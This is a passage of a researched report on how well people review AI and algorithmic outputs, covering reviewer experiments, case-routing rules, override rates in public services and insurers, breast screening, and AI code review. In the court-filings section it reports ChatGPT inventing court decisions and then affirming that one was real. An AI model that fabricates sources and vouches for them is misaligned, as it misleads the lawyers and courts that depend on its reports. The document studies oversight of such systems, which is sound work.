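AI assistance seems most promising when the standard is explicit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt claims. A default judgment is a court ruling against somebody who hasn't responded to a claim, so nobody may challenge the paperwork. Reviewers checked each case against specific legal requirements, such as evidence that the person agreed to the debt. The assistant improved their accuracy by 6.0 per cent and cut the time per requirement by more than 25 per cent. Accuracy improved mainly through greater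 precision, meaning a larger share of their positive findings were right.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to check a 2023 version of GPT-4 on subjects they mostly didn't know. Each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial opinion, saw the model's answer, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final opinion. Half also received a list of questions from the same model to guide their research.

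The guidance didn't help. People who received it were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research.

Even when the model was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after researching it, although less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. That is weak evidence when a person doesn't know where a contradiction would appear. Experts who examined the guidance on the model's wrong answers thought that only 39 per cent of the questions in the guidance were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

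In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues tested showing people arguments for both possible answers. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who could only talk to it were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who also saw both arguments. Seeing both arguments may have prevented some of the loss in accuracy, but it didn't make people more accurate than the model they were supposed to check.

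Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were right less often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy improves a quiz score but leaves unchecked the answers the person can't judge. These experiments tested simple forms of help, so they don't rule out better ones.

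### Who checks the assistant?

An AI assistant also makes errors, so somebody has to decide what it should look for and whether it is right. In the advertising study, less than half of the AI judge's findings about products were correct (a precision of 0.46), as judged by people who hadn't seen those findings. Reviewers accepted 75 per cent of them. If both figures describe the same mix of findings, at least 29 in every 100 were wrong but accepted, so the assistant probably led reviewers to reject some good scenes.

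An organisation can test an AI assistant on cases with known answers before anyone relies on it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes such a test. A researcher inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers, by deleting important clauses and altering others, and checked which ones AI reviewers found. Different models tended to catch different errors, so combining them worked well. But the test didn't measure false alarms, so an assistant that flagged every sentence would have scored perfectly.

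*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds clean papers to solve this problem. In each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning, AI reviewers received 45 copies with planted errors and 15 without. Three other AI models then decided which errors the reviewers had found. These three were unanimous in 93.5 per cent of their initial decisions, but models can share a mistake, so people would still need to check a sample of the decisions.

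Testing an assistant on known cases is a good way to measure its accuracy, but it is less informative about errors that nobody thought to plant. The assistant's accuracy also doesn't predict how people will use its advice. Jain and colleagues' assistant was less accurate than people on the difficult sentences, yet its quotations helped them. The organisation therefore has to test reviewers with the assistant, on both good and faulty outputs, and compare them with reviewers working alone.

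### Choosing which cases people review

A reviewer can't improve an AI's decisions on cases where she is less reliable than the AI. One solution is to let the AI decide when it is confident and send the rest to people. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and a majority of human ratings otherwise. This combination judged 89.3 per cent of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone.

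The improvement comes entirely from the 280 sentences that people judged. The AI was right about 60.5 per cent of them and people about 71.3 per cent. The gain over the whole set is therefore

(280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points.

The combination reached 91.3 per cent when people also saw search results and quotations. Some of this extra gain may be due to practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round open to people who had taken part before. In a still later round, the combination reached 90.3 per cent without assistance.

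Agarwal and colleagues developed a general rule for this choice. Suppose an AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and that its probabilities are calibrated, which means that statements given a probability of 80 per cent are true 80 per cent of the time. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees *x* decides correctly. To get the most right answers, the organisation should leave the case to the AI when

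max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*),

and send it to a person otherwise.

In an experiment to estimate *V*, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements, with probabilities from GPT-4o. When *x* was 0.5, they were right 62 per cent of the time, so they added useful information. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. Their main mistake was overconfidence in their own information, rather than too little confidence in the AI's.

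The researchers then tested five policies on new participants.

| Who decided | What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decided every case | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| People decided every case | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decided every case | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decided confident cases, people the rest | No AI probability for the individual case | 74.7% |
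| AI decided confident cases, people the rest | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time. Having people decide every case lowered accuracy, even with the AI's help, but having them decide only the uncertain cases raised it. Once the organisation had chosen the right cases for people to decide, showing them the AI's probability barely improved accuracy further.

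These policies treat every mistake as equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed bleed far worse than a false alarm would have to compare expected harm instead of accuracy, and would probably send more scans to doctors. It would also need calibrated probabilities, which Agarwal and colleagues obtained by comparing GPT-4o's scores with a large database of labelled statements. Few offices have a similar database. Because nobody reviews the cases where the AI is confident, an office using such a policy would also have to check a random sample of them to see whether that confidence was still justified.

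People have less to add as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from the behaviour of earlier participants, and it applies to facts that anyone can look up. A family doctor who can ask a patient which medicines she takes may have more to add.

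### Remedies and their evidence

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, checklists and worked examples | Reviewers lack a clear standard or apply different ones | Weak: very few direct trials with people reviewing AI outputs |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | The AI's answer shapes the reviewer's own judgment | Good for the first judgment; weak for the final decision |
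| Other forcing devices | Reviewers accept answers without thinking | Mixed: people catch more errors but also reject right answers |
| Explanations | Reviewers can't tell why the AI gave an answer | Mixed: they help mainly when they make checking easier |
| AI verdicts with confidence scores | Reviewers don't know when to rely on the AI | Unfavourable on difficult cases in one large study |
| Quotations and links to sources | Finding evidence takes too long | Moderate: one large study, but the benefit disappeared with practice |
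| Exploring evidence without a recommendation | Recommendations change how much evidence people require | Limited: one laboratory study, with slower decisions and no clear gain in accuracy |
| Planted errors | Nobody knows how many errors reviewers catch | Good as a measurement; little evidence as an incentive |
| Reasons for approval as well as rejection | Approving is easier than objecting | Weak and mostly indirect |
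| A second, independent reviewer | One person makes a mistake that another would catch | Moderate: a real gain, limited by shared mistakes |
| An AI assistant | Reviewers lack time or knowledge | Mixed: promising with explicit requirements, disappointing on unfamiliar subjects |
| Sending only uncertain cases to people | People overrule right answers and spend time where they add little | Good for fact-checking; depends on calibrated confidence |

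## Records of human review in public services, medicine and the professions

Offices that use automated systems seldom plant errors to test whether staff catch them, but they usually log how often staff change the system's answer. This override rate does not measure vigilance, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of it.

Suppose caseworkers review 10,000 automated decisions and change 100 of them, or 1 per cent. If the system made 100 errors, the caseworkers may have corrected them all. If it made 1,000, they corrected at most a tenth.

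In general, the override rate is

*o* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

where, as before, *p* is the base rate of errors, and *H* and *F* are the shares of wrong and right outputs that reviewers change. One number can't settle three unknowns. It sets a ceiling on the catch rate, *H* ≤ *o*/*p*, but the office needs to know *p* to use it. The catch rate could also be zero, because all 100 changes could have been mistakes.

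To find out what share of errors its caseworkers catch, the office has to judge a sample of decisions against an independent standard, including decisions the caseworkers accepted. Suppose an expert panel rechecks all 100 decisions that caseworkers changed and finds that 60 of the changes corrected an error. It also rechecks 400 of the 9,900 accepted decisions and finds 20 wrong, which suggests about 495 errors among all the accepted ones. The caseworkers therefore caught about 60 of 555 errors, or 11 per cent. Because the panel rechecked only 400 accepted decisions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 16 per cent.

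Few of the offices whose override rates are public have published a sample like this.

### Unemployment profiling in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It scored their answers to 24 questions and used the total to assign a profile. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while people in profile III could get very little. Caseworkers made the final decision.

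Staff in Poland seldom overrode the software's results. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put corrections below 4 per cent. Caseworkers had to justify a choice only if it differed from the software's. AlgorithmWatch adds that most staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

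Override rates can be low even when users are dissatisfied with the system. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

Caseworkers could also overrule the software in a way the log did not record. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that caseworkers sometimes influenced the result through the answers they entered. A caseworker who wanted someone in profile II could choose answers that produced that profile and then accept the recommendation, which the log would record as agreement.

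It is hard to say how common this was. The ministry designed the formula to put 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III, and later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent. HIIG, a German internet research institute, gave the actual shares as 2, 65 and 33 per cent. Recorded overrides can't fully explain the difference, because staff changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles and the share in profile I was 13 percentage points below the later target. Either the unemployed population or the answers that caseworkers entered differed from those in the ministry's pilot.

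Nobody can calculate how many errors the caseworkers missed, because there was no independent standard for which profile was right for a person. The law required help to be appropriate to a person's needs, but the ministry tuned the formula to put fixed proportions of people in each profile, without any statistical analysis of their needs or their chances of finding work. When it changed the proportions, it expected the change to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. Someone could move from one profile to another with the same answers.

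Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute had to set out which personal data the system could use, and the government ended profiling in 2019.

### Prison risk scores in Catalonia

Catalan prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, self-harm, be violent in prison or break the terms of their sentence. Staff use the results when deciding on matters such as prison leave and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes about 100 "validators" who review the results. In an interview about eleven years after the system was introduced, a justice department official estimated that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's in at least 95 per cent of cases. The article gives no count to support this estimate.

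The validators' job may explain much of this agreement. AlgorithmWatch says they decide whether the risk level matches the information their colleagues entered. The system calculates the level from that information by a fixed formula, so a validator who checks only this match should nearly always agree. Like the doctor who only compares a referral letter with the medical record, she would not be checking whether the underlying information is right.

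In Catalonia, unlike in Poland, auditors have compared the scores with what prisoners later did. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan authorities, covers assessments from 2010 to 2021. For violence inside prison, the full version of RisCanvi gave a high-risk rating to 56 per cent of the prisoners who were violent in the next six months and to 21 per cent of those who weren't.

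About 13 per cent of all assessments preceded such violence. If that share also holds for the full version, 1,000 assessments would include about 58 missed cases and 186 false alarms, or 244 wrong forecasts. Validators who changed 5 per cent of the results would have corrected at most 50 forecasts, about a fifth of the wrong ones.

But that isn't a fair measure of the validators. A reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, and a prisoner rated high risk may have stayed peaceful because staff watched him closely. The audit also counts medium risk as no warning. An official report from 2014 counted medium and high risk together, and by that count RisCanvi had flagged 77 per cent of those who went on to reoffend. The two figures concern different outcomes and periods, but any validator's score would change depending on how "medium" is counted.

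Dribia found that a short version of RisCanvi, which screens prisoners with ten questions, rated none of the prisoners who later broke the terms of their sentence as high risk. It gave that rating to 3.6 per cent of those who didn't. Breaches followed fewer than 1 per cent of assessments, so a validator reviewing single cases had almost no chance of noticing that the screening never caught them. The auditors also found that the cut-off in the running software differed from the one in its documentation.

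The prison service could have noticed this if its system had stored what happened after each assessment. Because it hadn't, the auditors had to work out the outcomes from incident reports, and for crimes after release they relied on a separate study of people who left prison in 2015. They recommended recording outcomes systematically and reporting on accuracy at least every six months.

Some cases never reached review. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid full assessment at the time. The justice department replied that some had just arrived or were awaiting trial. An override rate excludes prisoners without a valid full assessment because there was no result to override.

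RisCanvi was still in use in early 2025, and the department hoped to activate a recalibrated version that year. Older findings about RisCanvi may not describe it well. Euronews (2024) reports that one of its creators objected to an outside audit because the audit used data from 2015 and the algorithm had changed substantially since.

### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and to choose protective measures. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that, according to officials, police accepted the software's score about 95 per cent of the time. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, so this figure does not show how often they thought the score was too high. It also predates VioGén 2, the revised version Spain introduced in 2025.

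Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals who use VioGén and RisCanvi to set aside their own judgment. That may be true, but a 95 per cent acceptance rate can't establish it, since officers may have reached the same conclusions on their own.

The newspaper also reported a judicial review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. In each case, a reviewer can ask what the officer saw and whether she could have raised the score. The total is harder to interpret because most women in the system had scores that low, and a group that large can account for more than half the deaths even if each woman in it faces a lower risk than women with higher scores.

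VioGén and RisCanvi, like the Polish system, were far simpler than current AI models. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, considers that neither VioGén nor RisCanvi met the EU's legal definition of AI when her team studied them. A system's complexity may not much affect how people respond to its recommendations on a screen. But reviewers of these simpler systems could see a short list of factors, which reviewers of a large AI model usually can't.

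### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

The best public record of reviewers catching a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect there, software uses county records to give the family a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater estimated chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A call screener uses the score and the allegation to decide whether the county should investigate.

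For a time, a technical fault gave the software some wrong inputs, so some families' scores were too high or too low. Nothing on the screen marked these scores as wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had decided. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the software, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

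This is close to a planted-error test in a working office, except that the errors were accidental. The screeners probably did well because they had information that didn't depend on the faulty calculation, including the caller's account and their own reading of the family's records. A Polish caseworker who mainly had the answers she had just typed in was in a weaker position to catch errors.

The standard here was the score the software should have shown. The study is therefore good evidence that screeners noticed miscalculations, but not that they noticed cases where a correctly calculated score was a poor guide to a child's safety.

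In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of the county's decisions. They estimated that if the software had decided alone, the share of reports leading to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. Their results on accuracy were less clear-cut, and a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean the county investigated the right families.

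The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Allegheny's screeners disagreed with the software about a third of the time, many times the Polish rate. That rate would be a poor target elsewhere, because the screeners could have disagreed just as often by guessing. The evidence that they helped comes from comparing their decisions with corrected scores. The county was still using the software in 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining it.

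Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably do what such policies expect of them. He warns that a reviewer can therefore make a bad system look acceptable. Poland fits that description well. Allegheny qualifies his broad criticism by showing that reviewers with independent information can catch some errors. It also supports his demand that an agency produce evidence for its own form of review before relying on it.

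### Insurers' review of denied claims

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system at Cigna, an American health insurer. Software compared the test or treatment on a bill with a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they didn't match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

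At 1.2 seconds per claim, the reviews took about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the process dealt with routine, low-cost claims after patients had already received their care. Even so, nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the logged times alone show that the doctors can't have been checking whether the treatment was medically necessary for each patient. They signed in batches and could at most confirm that the software had found a mismatch. Patients sued the company in 2023.

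Managers at another insurer tried to control the override rate directly. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation an older patient would need after leaving hospital. In 2023, Ross and Herman reported in STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth said the prediction was only a guide. Under a target like that, a high rate of agreement shows that staff complied, but is almost no evidence of whether the predictions were right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also notes that operators who fear the consequences may leave a system's output alone even though they formally have the power to change it.

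The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth claim that its algorithm has an error rate of 90 per cent, because the company reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed. But they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If that is the share of denials that patients appealed, the reversals show that at least 0.18 per cent of all denials were wrong. The true rate might be far higher, since many sick people never appeal, but those who do probably have stronger cases than average. A random sample of denials that nobody appealed would help to establish the rate. The case was still going on in 2025, after a judge had dismissed some of the claims.

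### Breast screening and later diagnoses

Medicine can offer better records than most public offices, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis often shows who was right. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened for breast cancer at 12 German sites. Radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them. With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

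The AI marked the least suspicious scans as normal. It also raised an alarm if the radiologist had passed a scan that it rated highly suspicious, so that she could reconsider.

| Disagreement | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist passed the scan, the AI raised an alarm and she reconsidered | 541 | 204 |
| AI marked the scan normal, but radiologists investigated further | 1,905 | 20 |

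The radiologists rejected almost three-quarters of the AI's 3,959 alarms. The 1,077 they accepted led to the detection of 204 cancers that would otherwise have been missed at that screening. When radiologists overruled a "normal" mark, they found 20 cancers and called back about 95 women for each one. Whether the other 1,885 callbacks were worth it depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary callback, just as it did for the referral letters.

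The table leaves out the alarms that radiologists rejected. Few of the women with rejected alarms would have had a biopsy, and some may have had cancer. Hospitals can find out only by following everyone long enough to see which cancers appear later.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI chose which scans needed two readers and highlighted suspicious areas. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Cancers found between screening rounds numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI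 reduced the number of scan readings by 44 per cent.

This is strong evidence that one combination of people and AI was safe with less human review. It doesn't show how often a radiologist corrects the AI when it is wrong, because the trial compared whole arrangements. To find out, a hospital would still need to count cancers in scans that the AI rated low, as the German study began to do.

### Court filings with invented cases

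A professional's signature on a document is supposed to mean that somebody has checked it. The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them.

LoDuca did read the filing. He later told the judge that he had looked at how it flowed and whether it had any large grammatical errors, but he hadn't looked up any of the cases. The filing met that standard because invented cases don't disrupt the flow of an argument. Schwartz had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the reply was yes. That reply was worthless as a check because it wasn't independent of the output being checked.

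The airline's lawyers exposed the problem when they couldn't find the cited cases. Looking up each citation in a legal database before filing would have revealed it. The judge fined the two lawyers responsible for the filing and their firm $5,000.

A second signatory doesn't help if each assumes the other has checked. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge handling the dispute discovered the problem because he found the argument persuasive enough to look up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

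### A consultancy report and conference papers

The Australian government report mentioned earlier, which contained an invented quotation from a judgment, came from Deloitte's review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte carried out the review for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, the university researcher who drew attention to the errors, noticed that the report attributed a book to a colleague of his. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay part of the fee.

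There is no public account of what Deloitte's reviewers compared the text with before it went out. Someone at the department also accepted the report, and the department later said that the corrections didn't affect the recommendations, which suggests that it had been reading for substance. Searching the judgment for the quoted words would have shown within minutes that they weren't in it, and checking a library catalogue would have exposed the nonexistent book.

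Peer reviewers have let similar errors through. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that an AI had probably invented. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported that it had confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers it scanned, or about 1 per cent. The estimates cover different sets of papers, and "probably invented" is a looser test than "confirmed". Some of the references in the first estimate may be real, because an unusual abbreviation or a misspelt name can make a paper hard to find.

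Peer reviewers judge whether the research is new and sound, and a conference doesn't normally ask them to look up every entry in a bibliography. NeurIPS said that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. That is a reasonable defence of the reviewers, but it also means that no one had the job of checking that the references existed. Software could do most of this checking by searching for every title and passing the ones it can't find to a person.

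| Document | What the reviewers checked | Check that would have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* filing | Flow and grammar; ChatGPT's own assurance that a case was real | Look up each case in a legal database |
| *Lacey* brief | Nobody checked the citations | The same, by a named person at one of the firms |
| Deloitte report | Not publicly known | Find the quotation in the judgment and the book in a catalogue |
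| Conference papers | Mainly the quality of the research | Search for every reference and examine those that don't turn up |

These checks establish only that a source exists or contains the quoted words. A lawyer could cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, and a database search wouldn't catch the error. Someone would have to compare the lawyer's sentence with the relevant part of the case, which takes much longer. If firms respond to these scandals with automatic citation checks alone, they will still miss the errors that take the most work to find.

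### What the records leave out

A lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no public trace, and neither does a doctor who corrects a draft before sending it. The failures described above became public because an opponent, judge, researcher or journalist found them, so these examples can show how review fails but not how often. To estimate a catch rate, a law firm would have to keep its drafts and count the invented citations its lawyers removed.

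Outcomes are also easier to learn for some decisions than for others. Allegheny County learns more about the families it investigates than about those it doesn't, and insurers learn more about the denials that patients appeal than about the rest. A reviewer's mistakes can stay hidden if nobody checks what happened to the people whose cases she closed.

Most logs record only the reviewer's final decision. They don't show whether the reviewer opened the file, formed a view before seeing the recommendation, or altered an input to get the result she wanted. Timing data can sometimes prove that a check didn't happen, as with Cigna's reviews, which averaged 1.2 seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer checked anything, because she may have left the file open while doing something else.

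A more useful log would record the original inputs and every later change to them, the sources the reviewer opened, and her judgement before and after she saw the system's answer. At a job centre, this would have distinguished caseworkers who agreed with a profile from those who changed the inputs until the system produced the profile they wanted. It would also mean monitoring staff closely, and reviewers who know that the files they open are counted may start opening files just to raise the count.

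## Records of human review of AI-written code and AI agents

Software teams keep fuller records of review than most offices do. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect line by line. A reviewer comments on it, asks for corrections and approves it, and someone then merges it into the shared code. The site that hosts the code logs who took each step and when.

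Reviewers can judge the same change by several standards. Suppose the family practice wants to let patients download their referral letters, and a programmer has an AI model write the code. The change passes its automatic tests, which log in as a patient and confirm that the right letter arrives. It also meets the specification, because patients can now download their letters. But the web address of each letter contains a number, and a patient who alters the number gets somebody else's letter, so the change is insecure. The programmer might then fix this by pasting the same check into nine parts of the program. The code is now secure but hard to maintain, because the next person to update the check may miss one of the copies.

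Passing the tests is the easiest of these standards to apply because tests run automatically. But tests cover only the situations their author thought of. If the same AI model writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both, and the tests are no longer an independent standard.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of how AI affects code review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per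 cent of changes as AI-authored.

The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61. People reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89 per cent, and an AI reviewer examined about 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent.

The remaining human review was also less thorough. The table shows the shares and, assuming the starting shares apply to early 2025, what they imply for every 100 changes the company handled in those months.

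| What people did with a change | Share at the start | Share at the end | Changes at the start | Changes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% | about 50 | about 150 |
| Did not review it | 11% | 32% | 11 | about 99 |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Naito's capacity condition would predict this if people can't easily increase the time they spend on careful review. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But it is hard to believe that reviewers gave each change the same attention as before when they were silently approving twice as many, and the changes were longer.

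The delays fit this account. Before the rush, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours to go from first draft to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes together, the delay peaked near 66 hours and then shrank because more of them were skipping human review.

Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code lighter review than other code. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-labelled changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. The label wasn't assigned at random, so these differences may reflect the kind of work people give to AI.

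### Why reverts stayed flat

The share of changes that were *reverts* declined slightly at this company, although less human review might be expected to let more faults through. A team can revert a merged change that causes trouble by undoing it with another change.

The reviews that the company stopped doing may have caught little. Approval without comment was already the most common outcome at the start, and the company may have stopped review mainly for the safest changes. Reviewers also often comment on matters that would never lead to a revert. Haider and Zimmermann studied 19,450 comments on agent-written changes and found that they often concerned documentation, style and the arrangement of the code, according to a summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026).

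Another possibility is that AI reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch. The timing fits, since automated review spread as human review shrank. But the 84 per cent figure measures only how often an AI reviewer examined a change. He and colleagues have no data on how many faults these reviewers found or missed.

Reverts may also be a poor measure of harm. The share of changes that a team reverts is roughly

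*r* = *p* × *n* × *u*,

where *p* is the share of changes with a serious fault, *n* is the share of those faults that somebody notices, and *u* is the share of noticed faults that the team removes by undoing the change instead of patching it. If 4 per cent of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults and undo half of those, the revert rate is 1 per cent. If the faulty share doubles to 8 per cent but people notice only a quarter, the rate is still 1 per cent. Fewer people reading the code could easily lower *n*. The hole that exposes other patients' letters would add nothing to the revert rate until someone found it.

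At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were more likely to submit a fix in the week after merging an AI-labelled change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same amount. This suggests that they were busier in general rather than fixing the AI's mistakes.

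He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right. To learn more, a company could randomly assign low-risk changes to a human reviewer, an AI reviewer or no reviewer, then have specialists search a sample from each group for faults. If all three groups had equally many faults, review was catching little. If only the unreviewed group had more, AI review was a fair substitute for human review. The result might not apply to riskier changes, or to firms without this one's unlimited AI budget and many new projects.

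### What reviewers report

Logs can't show what a reviewer was looking for. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. About 78 per cent had reviewed at least ten AI-authored changes, and almost half had reviewed more than 40. 77.8 per cent had seen the number of changes needing review increase since AI-authored changes became common in their projects.

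The survey asked respondents how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it passed its tests. For most of them, passing the tests was not enough.

| Kind of change | Likely to accept if human-authored | Likely to accept if AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Rearranging code without altering what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
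| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest gap was for rearranged code. Tests can support the claim that nothing else has changed but can't prove it, so reviewers must partly rely on the author's understanding of the program. Respondents also said they put off reviewing AI-authored changes that had vague descriptions (64.9 per cent) or were very large and not broken into parts (51.0 per cent). In effect, they wanted submitters to supply the standard for review by explaining what the change was for and how they had checked it.

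These are self-reports, and people may remember their reviews as more careful than they were. The questions about human-authored changes always came first, and the AI version emphasised explanation more, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. They recruited largely through public projects and LinkedIn, which probably attracted people with strong views. The respondents' claims to be strict don't contradict the rise in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company, because a maintainer of a public project can leave a stranger's change unread, while an employee has to deal with her colleagues' work.

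### OpenAI's account of its own reviews

OpenAI has gone further than most companies in handing code review to AI, and has published its own figures, which no outsider has checked. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, automatically reviews every internal pull request. Pull request authors change the code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments.

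The designers chose to miss some faults in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that bothers them too often. They want the AI to comment only when

P(correct) × (cost saved) > (cost of checking) + P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a comment has an even chance of being right, takes five minutes to check and wastes another ten if it is wrong. It is worth making only if catching the fault would save more than 20 minutes. In signal detection terms, OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for commenting.

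The AI reviewer has a high threshold for commenting, so the lack of a comment is weak evidence that a change is sound. It commented on 36 per cent of the changes Codex wrote entirely by itself. Trębacz and colleagues can't say how many of the rest contained faults, because they tested the reviewer's catch rate only on problems that people had already confirmed. They warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They also say that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes afterwards, but give no figures.

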